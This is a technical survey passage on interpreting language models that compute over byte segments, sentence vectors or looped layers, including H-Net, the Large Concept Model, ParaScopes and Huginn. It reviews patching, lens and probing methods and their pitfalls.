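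In the invented example, a gradient estimate could therefore at best recover the fixed-boundary effect of 3.0, setting aside changes in the blend, while the effect with moving boundaries is 5.0. The second derivative doesn't capture the jump either, because the decision is flat on both sides of the threshold. More steps wouldn't help, since each one would extrapolate from a point before or after the jump. The reliability score could also be close to zero, which would make the estimate look trustworthy. Zhang and Wang tested only ordinary token models, so this is a deduction from their assumptions and H-Net's equations.

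The gradient that software returns for H-Net also includes a term that attribution patching should not count. To train the boundary module, Hwang and colleagues multiply each expanded unit by a factor that always equals 1 when the model runs, but that the backward pass treats as the module's confidence. This trick, the straight-through estimator, gives training a useful signal, but it makes attribution patching include the effect of changing a factor that never changes. An analyst can replace the factor with a constant 1, which leaves the output the same and gives the correct gradient for fixed boundaries.

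Rozental accepts a related bias in Zonkey, whose training gradient ignores how the boundary probabilities affect which units the network computes. A gradient that is good enough for training can still give a wrong estimate of a particular patch's effect.

Attribution patching could still serve as a first screen. In a one-stage H-Net, patches in the main network can't move a boundary, so attribution patching should be about as reliable there as in an ordinary transformer. For patches in the encoder, the researcher can rerun just the encoder and the boundary module to see whether any boundary changes. This takes little compute because most of the layers are in the main network. Any patch that changes a boundary needs a full run.

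### What a byte-segment circuit would require

There appears to be no published circuit study of the Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net or any similar model. The nearest work is Wang and colleagues' study of copying, but they used a flat byte model and didn't isolate a circuit.

Schemas seem like the best starting point, because a researcher can assign roles to bytes before the model runs. Each unit would then take the role of the bytes read since the previous boundary. Some roles would have no unit of their own, for example when one segment covers both a verb and its object. Haklay and colleagues allow empty spans, so the procedure would still run, but it would attribute to the verb's connections effects that may come from the object.

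The list of components also needs changing. A one-stage H-Net has attention heads only in its main network, so the query, key and value connections exist only there. In the two-stage H-Nets of Hwang and colleagues, the inner encoder and decoder also have one attention layer each. Where there are Mamba-2 layers instead, each whole layer at a particular position could reasonably be treated as a component. The boundary module should be a separate component in the circuit, because without it we can't explain why the main network received the units it did.

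The standard test of a circuit disables every connection outside it and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. In an H-Net, disabling parts of the encoder could also move the segment boundaries. If the researcher prevents this by supplying the full model's boundaries, the circuit looks more complete than it is, because it does not have to produce the segmentation itself. Running the test with and without the supplied boundaries would show how much the circuit depends on them.

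Combining scores from separate patches is risky even without learned boundaries. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that a score measured at one site can't in general be reused elsewhere in a circuit explanation, though it describes its evidence from trained models as exploratory. In an H-Net, two scores may also come from runs with different numbers of units. Adding the scores would ignore any interaction between content and segmentation.

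Circuit tracing might still be possible when a unit covers several roles. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximate an activation as a sum of parts, each combining a word with its role. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", this approximation accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the activation at the full stop in three language models. If the units of a byte-segment model have the same structure, a researcher could replace the subject's part of a unit without changing the verb's part. But Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves and used a single sentence template, so it is unclear how well this would work on ordinary text.

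## Models that compute over sentences or concepts

Units that cover several roles are an occasional problem in byte-segment models, but in a sentence-level model nearly every unit covers a subject, a verb and whatever else the sentence contains. Some of these models come with a decoder that turns a unit back into text, which makes their units unusually easy to read. However, the decoded text can easily mislead, because a decoder trained to produce good sentences will produce one from almost any vector.

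### The Large Concept Model

Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), described in *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024), predicts the next sentence instead of the next token.

1. A program splits the text into sentences and breaks up any that are longer than 200 characters.
2. An existing encoder, SONAR, turns each sentence into one vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. A transformer reads the vectors so far and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
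4. SONAR's decoder writes the predicted vector out as text.

SONAR is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change while the LCM trains. *SONAR* (2023) presents it as a shared space for text in 200 languages and for speech. Its training loss, as *SPARTA* (2025) gives it, has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AE/DAE}}.$$

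The first part of SONAR's training objective trains the decoder to translate a sentence from its vector. The second pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together, and the third trains the model to reproduce the original sentence, sometimes from a damaged copy. Two of the three parts favour information that translation preserves, so a SONAR vector probably preserves meaning better than exact wording.

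The simplest version of the model, Base-LCM, is trained to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the true next vector. Many sentences could come next, and the prediction that minimises the expected loss is the average of their vectors. If a story could continue with "She opened the door" or "She went back to sleep", that average may not correspond to any sentence. The diffusion versions avoid this by starting from random noise and refining it, usually in 40 steps, into a vector for one possible continuation.

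Barrault and colleagues measured how well each model's output fits its context by testing how much the preceding text helps GPT-2 predict the generated sentence. On web text, Base-LCM scored −0.105, which means its sentences had almost no detectable connection to what came before them. The diffusion version, called Two-Tower, scored 1.134.

The LCM's decision to stop writing is easy to interpret without a decoder. Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text.", and the model stops when its predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that sentence's vector. It also stops if it nearly repeats its previous vector. An analyst can track the similarity to "End of text." after each sentence to see how close the model is to stopping.

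### Training through the decoder

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, keep the SONAR space but change the loss. Their model predicts a vector $\hat{e}_t$ for sentence $t$. The frozen decoder then uses that vector to predict the true sentence token by token, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_i \log p_D(s_{t,i} \mid \hat{e}_t,\, s_{t,<i}),$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of the sentence and $p_D$ is the decoder's probability.

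In SONAR-LLM, any predicted vector $\hat{e}_t$ that makes the decoder produce the right tokens satisfies the loss, even if it is far from the SONAR vector of the true sentence. During training, the decoder also sees the earlier tokens of the true sentence, so the vector only has to supply the information those tokens don't. Looking up the known sentence whose vector is nearest to the prediction is a reasonable way to interpret an LCM's output, but it could be misleading for SONAR-LLM.

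The new loss produces better text. After training on simple children's stories, the largest SONAR-LLM scored 7.1 for grammar, with GPT-4o as the judge. A diffusion LCM scored 3.9, an LCM trained on squared distance scored 2.1, and an ordinary language model scored 9.1.

In a side experiment, Dragunov and colleagues fine-tuned larger models to retrieve exact numbers from long texts, and the models were correct 21.6 percent of the time. Training the decoder as well raised accuracy to 41 percent. The encoder stayed frozen, so in many of the earlier failures the number was probably recoverable from SONAR's vectors. A number's absence from a decoded sentence is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

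### Shorter units with learned content

Other models learn their own vectors, each covering about four tokens. CALM compresses a fixed number of tokens into one continuous vector. ConceptLM, the model in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, averages the activations of each group of four tokens and uses a few extra layers, trained to predict the next average. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) scales this design to 8.9 billion parameters, with eight concept layers between two stacks of 16 token layers.

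In NCP-ArchPreview, the model adds each predicted four-token average to the activations it uses to predict those tokens. The unit is therefore a prediction, which an analyst can compare with the actual average once the tokens exist.

The name "concept" overstates what some of these averages represent. The GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM average vectors before the first layer, where each vector is just a token embedding plus a position embedding. Reordering the four tokens in a group doesn't change their average, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same result within one group. NCP-ArchPreview averages activations after 16 layers, when each one already reflects its context.

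The model in *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also learns where a concept begins and ends. It finds boundaries from its own activations, and at the setting the paper recommends, a concept averages four tokens. The ConceptLM paper describes this as H-Net's approach applied to tokens. If so, a patch in the early layers could change the number of units, as in H-Net. None of the other models in the table has this problem.

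| Model | One unit covers | Does the model learn the extent? | Does the model learn the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | A sentence, or part of a long one | No | No, SONAR is frozen |
| SONAR-LLM | A sentence | No | Only for predicted vectors |
| CALM | A fixed number of tokens | No | Yes |
| ConceptLM | Four tokens | No | Yes |
| NCP-ArchPreview | Four tokens | No | Yes |
| Dynamic Large Concept Models | About four tokens on average | Yes | Yes |

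The LCM's sentence splitter and encoder are trained networks too, but their training finished before the LCM's began.

### What the vector determined and what the decoder added

Suppose a decoder turns a vector into "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The vector may have determined the tower but not the city, because a decoder that has just written "The Eiffel Tower is in" will probably write "Paris" anyway.

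A blank-input control can separate the two. The researcher computes the probability of each word twice, once with the real vector $x$ and once with an uninformative one $\bar{x}$, such as the average over many sentences:

$$\Delta_i = \log p_D(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) - \log p_D(s_i \mid \bar{x}, s_{<i}).$$

In an invented example, "Eiffel" has a probability of 0.95 with the real vector and 0.0001 with the blank one, so its $\Delta$ is 9.2. "Paris" has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90, so its $\Delta$ is 0.09. Both words appear in the output, but only "Eiffel" is evidence about what the vector contains. The vector might still contain the city, which the researcher could test by encoding "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and checking whether "Rome" appears in the output.

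Barrault and colleagues use a different check, the round trip, which decodes a predicted vector into text and encodes that text again. The table gives the prediction's average distance from the true next sentence on web text, before and after the round trip.

| Model | Predicted vector | After decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 |
| Two-Tower diffusion LCM | 0.265 | 0.261 |

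Base-LCM's vectors must have moved by at least 0.057 on average, the difference between the two distances. This fits the averaging problem, since the decoder apparently replaced a blend of sentences with one plausible sentence nearby. Someone reading only the text would not know that the vector had been a blend. The diffusion model's figures are less reassuring than they look, because two points can be equally far from a third without being close to each other. Reporting the distance between each vector and its own re-encoding would be better.

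A round trip can also succeed when the text is wrong. If a date has little effect on the encoder's output, the decoder can change the date and the re-encoded vector will be almost the same.

Even the vectors of real sentences don't decode to exactly the original wording. On web text, SONAR's original decoder achieved a BLEU score of 75.7, where BLEU measures overlap in wording and 100 is a perfect match. Barrault and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoder on vectors with added noise, using a sample of the LCM's training text, and the score rose to 87.5. The encoder was the same, so the original decoder seems to have failed to recover some information about wording that the vectors contained. But some of the gain may come from better guessing, because the new decoder had seen more text of this kind. The blank-input control would help distinguish these explanations.

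Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, use repeated encoding and decoding to detect when SONAR's decoder fails, and they report that the detector is accurate. They also find that some SONAR dimensions are especially sensitive to perturbation and can signal these failures.

### How fragile a sentence vector is

A perturbation control adds noise to a vector and checks whether the decoded text changes. Barrault and colleagues define the fragility of a text $w$ with SONAR vector $x$ as

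$$\text{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\bigl[\text{score}(w,\, w_{\alpha,\epsilon})\bigr],$$

where $w_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the text decoded from $\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and they rescale the vector first so that all its dimensions have a similar spread. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the vector and the noise contribute about equally. The score is either BLEU or the cosine similarity of the two texts according to an unrelated encoder, which is more forgiving of paraphrases.

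They applied nine noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, to each of 50 million text fragments. Across sentence lengths and both decoders, average BLEU ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and average cosine similarity ranged from roughly 0.72 to 0.86. Noise appears to destroy the wording well before the gist. However, the cosine similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline, because text encoders often give unrelated sentences a similarity well above zero.

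*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a quick check of SONAR with noise vectors about 0.03 long, about a ninth of the distance between a Two-Tower prediction and the true next sentence. Because the noise is so small, even a perfect result would not show how the decoder behaves on an LCM's predictions.

A stable reading can still be unfaithful. "Paris" might appear at every noise level because the decoder supplies it by default. The blank-input control identifies details like this, which hardly depend on the vector, while the noise test identifies details that small changes to the vector would alter. A detail that passes both tests is much better evidence of what the vector encodes.

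### ParaScopes: reading the next paragraph

Researchers can also use SONAR's decoder to study a model that doesn't use SONAR. *PARASCOPES* (Pochinkov, Volkova et al., 2025) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations at the blank line before a paragraph to try to recover the paragraph the model was about to write. The paper counts the model as planning a paragraph if its activations reveal the paragraph's content before the model writes it. For the study, the model generated up to a million texts containing about ten million paragraphs.

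The continuation method needs no training. It runs the model on only a start marker and a blank line, copies in the original activations at the blank line, and generates up to 128 tokens. The other method trains a linear map from the activations to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph, and SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into text.

The table compares both methods with several baselines. One text embedding model provided the similarities, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rest.

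| Source of the text | Mean similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | At least basic shared details | At least moderate shared details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 4% | | |
| Blank context plus the first 5 tokens | 0.50 | | 55% | 17% |
| Blank context plus the first 10 tokens | | 51% | | |
| Continuation | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
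| Regenerated with the full context | 0.82 | 99% | | 79% |
| Real paragraph through SONAR and back | 0.94 | | | |

Both methods clearly beat the blank context, and the 0.94 in the last row shows that SONAR itself doesn't limit the linear map. The scores depend somewhat on the embedding model. With a different one, continuation fell to 0.33 and the linear map to 0.51, while the five-token baseline scored 0.44. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network didn't help (0.50).

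The two methods fail in different ways. The linear map usually gets the subject right but rarely the specifics. Like Base-LCM, it may be predicting an average of the paragraphs that could follow, which the decoder then turns into generic text. Continuation sometimes misses the task entirely and sometimes gets quite close.

Pochinkov and colleagues summarise the result as equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. This means that we can learn about as much from the activations as from the first five tokens of the paragraph alone, not that the model's next five tokens are already fixed.

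The baselines also do not rule out a simpler explanation, that the activation records only the topic so far. A document about volcanoes will probably continue to be about volcanoes, and none of the weak baselines has access to the earlier text, so such an activation would easily beat a blank context. A fairer baseline would train the same linear map on the SONAR vector of the previous paragraph. Another option is to check whether the decoded text resembles the next paragraph more than it resembles other paragraphs of the same document.

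A further experiment partly answers this. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics and ran the continuation method at each token near the break. Over 20 pairs, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. In a text that moved from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture, similarity to the first topic fell from about 0.5 to between 0.20 and 0.30 at the blank line. The activation at the blank line evidently contains more than a record of what the model has just been writing about.

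They also tested which layers most influence the topic of the continuation, by combining the lower layers' activations from one run with the upper layers' activations from another. In one run the model was about to describe polycystic kidney disease, and in the other, monster trucks. In a 42-layer model, the layers between about 25 and 35 had the most influence, and those below 25 had little.

In this layer experiment, the prompt specified the second topic, so the model only had to retrieve it from the prompt at the right moment rather than choose one. This is a modest kind of planning, and the timing suggests that it happens late. Pochinkov and colleagues describe Gemma as relatively myopic.

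Evidence for longer plans is weaker still. A similar linear map was trained to predict an outline of the whole answer from the activations just after the prompt. The decoded outline matched the subject of the real one at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but shared even basic details in only 24 percent. The prompts described the topics to cover, so even the subject matches are unsurprising.

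The experiments support only the conclusion that, at a paragraph break, these models' activations contain the subject of the next paragraph and sometimes a few of its details. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open whether the models depend on that information. In the continuation method, the copied activations are the only source of information, whereas a model writing normally can look back at the prompt. A more direct test would be to replace the blank line's activations in the original context and see whether the next paragraph changes subject.

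### Codebooks as ready-made dictionaries

ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview have no sentence decoder for their units, but they do have codebooks, which are short lists of learned vectors. NCP-ArchPreview cuts each average of 4,096 numbers into 32 slices of 128. Each slice has its own codebook with 128 entries, and the model finds the nearest entry:

$$n^s = \arg\min_n \lVert c^s - e^s_n \rVert^2,$$

where $c^s$ is slice $s$ of the average and $e^s_n$ is entry $n$ of that slice's codebook. Every group of four tokens thus gets 32 code numbers. There are only 4,096 entries altogether, so an analyst could count how often each one occurs and collect the texts that produce it, without training an SAE.

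The model uses those code numbers only to train the codebooks, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the units it computes with. In training, the concept layers take the continuous averages as input and predict a weighted mix of codebook entries, $\hat{c}^s = \sum_n \pi^s_n e^s_n$. If two entries have a weight of 0.5 each, the later layers receive the midpoint between them, which may resemble neither. It is better to record all the weights, because a log of only the top entry would miss this mixing.

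An entry need not have a single meaning either. The slices fall at fixed places in the vector, so a direction for the past tense, for example, could be spread over all 32. One entry could then be the nearest match for groups of tokens that have little in common. A good control would be to rotate the averages randomly, learn new codebooks for the rotated slices, and ask readers to name the entries of both sets. If the rotated entries are just as easy to name, the model's own codebooks are no more meaningful than those learned after a random rotation.

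A small codebook also does not force the codes to be abstract. Thirty-two codes, each chosen from 128 entries, can hold 224 bits, while specifying four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 66. The codes could therefore in principle identify the exact tokens, the same problem that *Tokenized SAEs* found in ordinary SAEs. Training a classifier to predict the four tokens from the 32 codes would show to what extent they do.

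Training only Intern-NCP's codebooks and the layers that predict their entries, about 17 million parameters, raised the model's average score on programming tests from 30.04 to 32.69. The rest of the model was frozen. The codebooks contain only 32 × 128 × 128 numbers, or about half a million, so nearly all the trained parameters are in the prediction layers. The result therefore shows that the concept pathway affects the output, but it doesn't establish that the codebooks hold usable knowledge, and it shows very little about what their entries mean.

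The codes also don't capture some of the information that passes between the parts of NCP-ArchPreview. Extra connections carry activations from the early token layers directly into the concept layers and the late token layers. Within each part, a layer's output can be a mix of the states at all earlier depths, with weights that depend on the input. Activations at successive layers are then no longer successive states of one running sum, which weakens the case for applying the logit lens to them.

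Barrault and colleagues' quantised LCM uses codebooks differently, in a way that is easier to interpret. It has 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries, and each codebook encodes what the previous ones left over. An analyst could decode the sum of the entries chosen from the first five codebooks, then from the first ten, and see the sentence become more specific. However, a later entry's meaning depends on the earlier ones, so it makes little sense to name it by itself. The codes also lose a fair amount of information, since even with all 64, the original decoder reached only about 70 percent of its usual BLEU score.

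### Probes and patches on sentence vectors

Nobody appears to have published an SAE trained on SONAR vectors or on the activations of an LCM. The nearest thing to a probe is a small network that Barrault and colleagues trained to predict fragility from a SONAR vector, because measuring fragility directly was too slow. They used its predictions to give fragile sentences less weight in training. The resulting LCM was better at picking the true next sentence from others in a batch (80.7 percent on Wikipedia, compared with 78.8), which suggests that the predictions carried some information.

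Allesiardo and colleagues also tried changing the sensitive dimensions to repair decoding failures. Single dimensions are a crude choice, since a property may lie along a direction that combines many of them. An SAE could look for such directions in SONAR vectors, which the main network takes as input, unlike the averages used for chunk-level SAEs. To test a feature quickly, a researcher could add its direction to a sentence's vector, decode the result, and check whether the sentence changes as the feature's name predicts. The controls above would help rule out changes that any direction of the same length would cause.

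Activation patching is in some ways easier in an LCM than in H-Net. The list of sentences is complete before the main network starts, and two prompts with the same number of sentences line up unit by unit. Distances between vectors could replace the usual difference between logits as the score:

$$S = \lVert \hat{x} - x_{\text{Rome}} \rVert - \lVert \hat{x} - x_{\text{Paris}} \rVert,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the predicted vector and the other two are the SONAR vectors of "It is in Rome" and "It is in Paris". The score is positive when the prediction is closer to the Paris sentence. It works best if the two sentences differ in nothing else, because a difference in length or style would also affect the distances.

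The diffusion versions start each prediction from random noise, so the patched and unpatched runs should start from the same noise. Otherwise, chance differences may look like an effect of the patch. In the Two-Tower model, five layers process the earlier sentences and 13 others refine the prediction. Patching one of the five is straightforward, but the 13 run again at every refinement step, usually 40 times per sentence. Each of these layers therefore produces a different activation at each step, and the researcher has to decide which to patch.

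## What one pass through a repeated block does

In the diffusion version of the Large Concept Model, the same layer produces a different activation at every refinement step. Looped models predict the next token as ordinary transformers do, but their layers also produce a different activation on each pass through the repeated block. Token positions still line up between prompts, but the contribution of each pass is harder to identify, because a later pass might carry out the next step of a calculation or only refine an existing answer.

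### One block, many passes

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, give a general formula for these models. With $K$ loop steps,

$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{t+1} = F_\theta(h_t)\ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, K-1, \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_K).$$

The repeated block $F_\theta$ uses the same weights $\theta$ at every loop step. $P$ is whatever runs once before the loop, and $G$ is whatever runs once after it. Some models also feed the encoded input $e$ back in at every step, so that $h_{t+1} = F_\theta(h_t, e)$. Others give each step its own small weight corrections.

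Looping adds computation without adding weights, and it may change what a model is good at. In one comparison that Le and colleagues discuss, a 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for a model with 24 separate layers. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. Nanbeige4.2-3B loops a larger stack, running the same 22 layers twice, according to Raschka, who writes about model architectures.

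Most interpretability work on looped language models is on the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn and the two Ouro models. Huginn differs from the Ouro models in almost every respect that matters here.

| | Huginn | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated block | 4 layers, with 2 before and 2 after | All 48 layers |
| Loop steps | Random number in training, chosen freely later | 4 |
| Starting state | Random noise | Token embeddings |
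| Input fed back in at each step? | Yes | No |
| Where training scores predictions | After the last loop step | After every loop step |

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, number every application of a layer in order, starting from zero. By that count, layer 20 of Ouro-2.6B is the 21st of the 48 layers on the first pass, while layer 20 of Huginn is the third layer of the block on the fifth pass. An activation therefore needs an index for its place in the block and another for the loop step, in addition to its token position. Wang and Reid warn that an ordinary activation recorder silently keeps only the last loop step.

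In the looped model of *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), attention never reaches back to an earlier loop step, so each step passes information to the next only through its final state. This makes it simpler to study what passes between steps, because copying that state at every token position transfers everything the next step will receive. Huginn has a second channel because it also feeds the input back in.

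### Readings that jump from layer to layer

Models can solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought. Looped models might instead carry out these steps inside the loop, where nobody can read them. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn. They gave it 16 loop steps and asked it 2,000 questions that combined three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) * 2, telling it to answer without writing out any working. Huginn answered 19 percent correctly.

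They read every layer with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which passes the activation through Huginn's last two layers before applying the output matrix. Over 100 questions, the rank of the token that the model eventually output rose and fell with every pass. After the first layer of the block, the logit lens gave digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification" for the same activations. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", and the coda lens gave digits.

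The coda lens result arises because the closing layers receive only the output of the block's fourth layer in training and never learn to decode the outputs of the other three. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output must work as input to both the closing layers and the next loop step.

To test whether Huginn worked in steps, they kept 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were two different single digits. For 2 * 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should have climbed the ranking before the 7. Instead, both climbed quickly in the first few loop steps, with the answer ahead. In most examples, though, the two changed places around loop step 6.

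This is fairly weak evidence against hidden steps. The comparison token was the word "the", not a number, so the 6 might have climbed only because Huginn was about to write some digit. A random digit would have been a better control. Sums this small may also need no intermediate step, because a model can memorize them.

The behavioural results are more convincing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn's accuracy without written working rose from 3.1 percent at 4 loop steps to 4.9 percent at 32, and did not improve further up to 256. With written working, it reached 24.9 percent under the stricter scoring. Extra loop steps therefore helped Huginn much less than writing out its working did.

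### States that settle and cycle at once

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the jumps between layers. It shows that if a block reaches a fixed point, meaning that another pass returns the same state, then each layer within the block has its own fixed point. These points can be far apart, so the state can jump between layers even when it no longer changes from one pass to the next.

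In a simple example, a block has two "layers" that work on a single number. The first halves the number and adds 1, and the second adds 2. Starting from 0, the values are 1, 3, 2.5, 4.5, 3.25, 5.25 and so on. The value after the first layer approaches 4 and the value after the second approaches 6. The number therefore settles if we compare the same place in the block across loop steps, but it keeps alternating between values near 4 and 6 if we read the layers in order. The jumps that Lu and colleagues found could likewise persist even if Huginn's later passes changed nothing. Their rank test avoids this problem because it compares the same place at different loop steps.

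Blayney and colleagues ran looped models on 256 GSM8K questions and compared the state at each loop step with the state at step 128 to measure whether it settled. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a looped conversion of Llama all settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting.

Feeding the input back in seems to be an important part of the difference. In untrained 12-layer models, no version settled without it, and most versions settled with it. The exception was Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers, which stayed unstable either way. For models that don't normalise the running state, the update can be written as

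$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \text{nonlinear terms}.$$

The spectral radius of $A$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether the effect of earlier states fades under the linear part. In the converted Llama it is 0.48. If the nonlinear terms are ignored, a difference between two states shrinks to roughly 3 percent of its original size in five loop steps (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), whereas with a radius of 1 it need not shrink at all. Blayney and colleagues got results consistent with this when they set the radius by hand in small Parcae-style models. At loop counts beyond those used in training, the model with a radius of 0.25 still worked, while the predictions of the model with a radius of 1.0 got worse.

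They also asked whether the usual stages of processing stretch across the whole run or repeat in each pass. In ordinary transformers, attention is broad in some layers and narrow in others, probes work best on the middle layers, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. In Ouro, each pass goes through a similar sequence. In later passes, the early layers undo some of the refinement, so logit lens accuracy falls and then recovers within one pass. In the converted Llama, the layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages, and the block repeats the middle ones.

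Huginn's attention stages don't match those of any ordinary model tested, but its probe accuracy on multiple-choice questions rises for about ten loop steps before levelling off. The attention measure is coarse, since two passes can spread attention equally widely and still move different information. Still, the results establish that a pass resembles a run of a whole model more than a run of part of one.

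### A lens fitted to the loop

Wang and Reid tried a readout made for the loop. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation $h_v$ affects the activation at some later target, averages this over many texts, and then applies the output matrix:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \text{reading} = W_U J_v h_v.$$

They fitted it on 1,000 passages for both Huginn and Ouro-2.6B. When the target was the end of the whole run, Ouro's first three passes appeared to contain only punctuation, but readable content appeared when the target was the end of the same pass. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the middle layers gave "boots" and "footwear" on the first pass. On the second pass they gave "Italy", a word not in the prompt, and the last two passes kept it. For an easier question about the city with the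 Eiffel Tower, "Paris" already ranked first at the end of the first pass. The answer to 47 + 38 settled in the middle layers only on the fourth pass.

These are single prompts, but in ordinary text the prediction after the third pass already matched the final one for 92 percent of tokens. This also suggests that most of the computation is done by then and that hard cases take longer.

In Huginn, each lens worked only within one or two loop steps of its target. Lenses aimed at different steps all gave "Tokyo" as the capital of "the country famous for sushi", from the second or third loop step through to the last. Although the answer appears early, Huginn evidently recomputes it from its input at every step and retains very little between steps. When Wang and Reid cut off the fed-back input halfway through, the correct answer's median rank dropped from 11 to 2,749 within one loop step and then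 to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they swapped in the input of a different prompt, the output changed to that prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even with only four of the 16 loop steps left.

A change made early in Huginn's loop fades within about two steps, so a patch with no effect doesn't show that the activation was unimportant when the model computed it. Ouro doesn't feed the input back in, but each pass rebuilds the content differently, and Wang and Reid had to keep their edits in place through all the remaining passes.

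The better lens doesn't overturn Lu and colleagues' negative result, because they also saw the answer arrive by the third step and stay. A lens can find a two-step calculation only in a model that can do one. On another version of the boot riddle, Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro", and Italy barely appeared anywhere in its loop.

### How the number of steps grows

A different approach avoids reading the content of the loop at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, ask how many loop steps a model needs as the problem gets longer. For an input of length $n$ and a position $i$, they define the convergence time as the first loop step from which the decoded answer $\hat{y}_i$ no longer changes:

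$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} = \hat{y}_i^{\,K} \text{ for all } t \ge k\}.$$

The largest $\tau$ over all positions gives the time for the whole input. How it grows with $n$ points to the mechanism.

Suppose each token is an instruction for rearranging a few objects, and the model must report the combined rearrangement after every token. A shortcut uses some regularity to get every answer in a fixed number of steps, say three. A parallel scan combines neighbours, so that a position covers two instructions after one step, four after two and eight after three. A serial method works along the input one position at a time, using each result to compute the next.

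| Mechanism | Growth | Loop steps for $n = 8$ | Loop steps for $n = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (three steps assumed) | Constant | 3 | 3 |
| Parallel scan | $\log_2 n$ | 3 | 6 |
| Serial, one position per step | $n$ | 8 | 64 |
| Serial, two positions per step | $n/2$ | 4 | 32 |

At $n = 8$, the shortcut and the scan take the same time, so they can't be distinguished by timing them at that length alone. At $n = 64$, the shortcut takes no longer than before, the scan takes twice as long, and the serial method takes eight times as long, regardless of its speed.

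Zhang and colleagues trained small looped models, with at most 25 million parameters, on such tasks. Those that learned to combine rearrangements of four objects, or a set of 60 rearrangements of five, worked serially, with each loop step extending the solved part of the input by a roughly constant number of positions. Models trained with as many loop steps as tokens solved 1.00 positions per step, those with half as many steps solved 2.00, and those with a quarter as many solved 4.00. Across 23 models, the number of positions solved per step was almost exactly proportional to the number required in training. One loop step therefore corresponds to one step of the algorithm only in models whose training required one position per step.

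Patching supports the serial account. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position and loop step, the change disrupted only later positions that the model had not yet solved. The boundary between disrupted and undisrupted positions moved along the input at the speed measured from $\tau$. Most models they tested never repaired a solved position whose state had been replaced, but one restored it almost completely. If a patch doesn't change the output of such a model, the replaced state may not have mattered, or the model may have restored it.

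Extra loop steps improved accuracy up to a point. On inputs of 32 tokens, one group of models averaged 38 percent accuracy with 4 loop steps and 97 percent with 16, but 78 percent with 48.

The study also gives a reason for caution when comparing loop steps. Once a state has settled, another pass returns the same state, so skipping that pass changes nothing, successive passes look identical, and any feature dictionary gives the same features for both. These comparisons don't show what happened before the state settled. In 50 models that could be tested, skipping a single loop step never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, yet the larger group they came from ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer inputs.

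### Following a chain of known steps

Convergence time shows only the pace of a calculation. To learn what the state contains, researchers need a task in which every intermediate result is known. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small models a shuffled list of links that join 16 nodes in a ring, a starting node, and a number of hops to follow. They write 4 × 8 for a block of four layers run eight times.

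The looped 4 × 8 model learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary model with 32 separate layers never learned it under the same training, but succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate. The two kinds of model solved the task differently. In the looped model, linear probes found the first, second and third nodes in order over successive passes. In the ordinary model, they found almost nothing in the first 25 layers, and in the main four-hop example all the nodes then appeared between layers 26 and 30.

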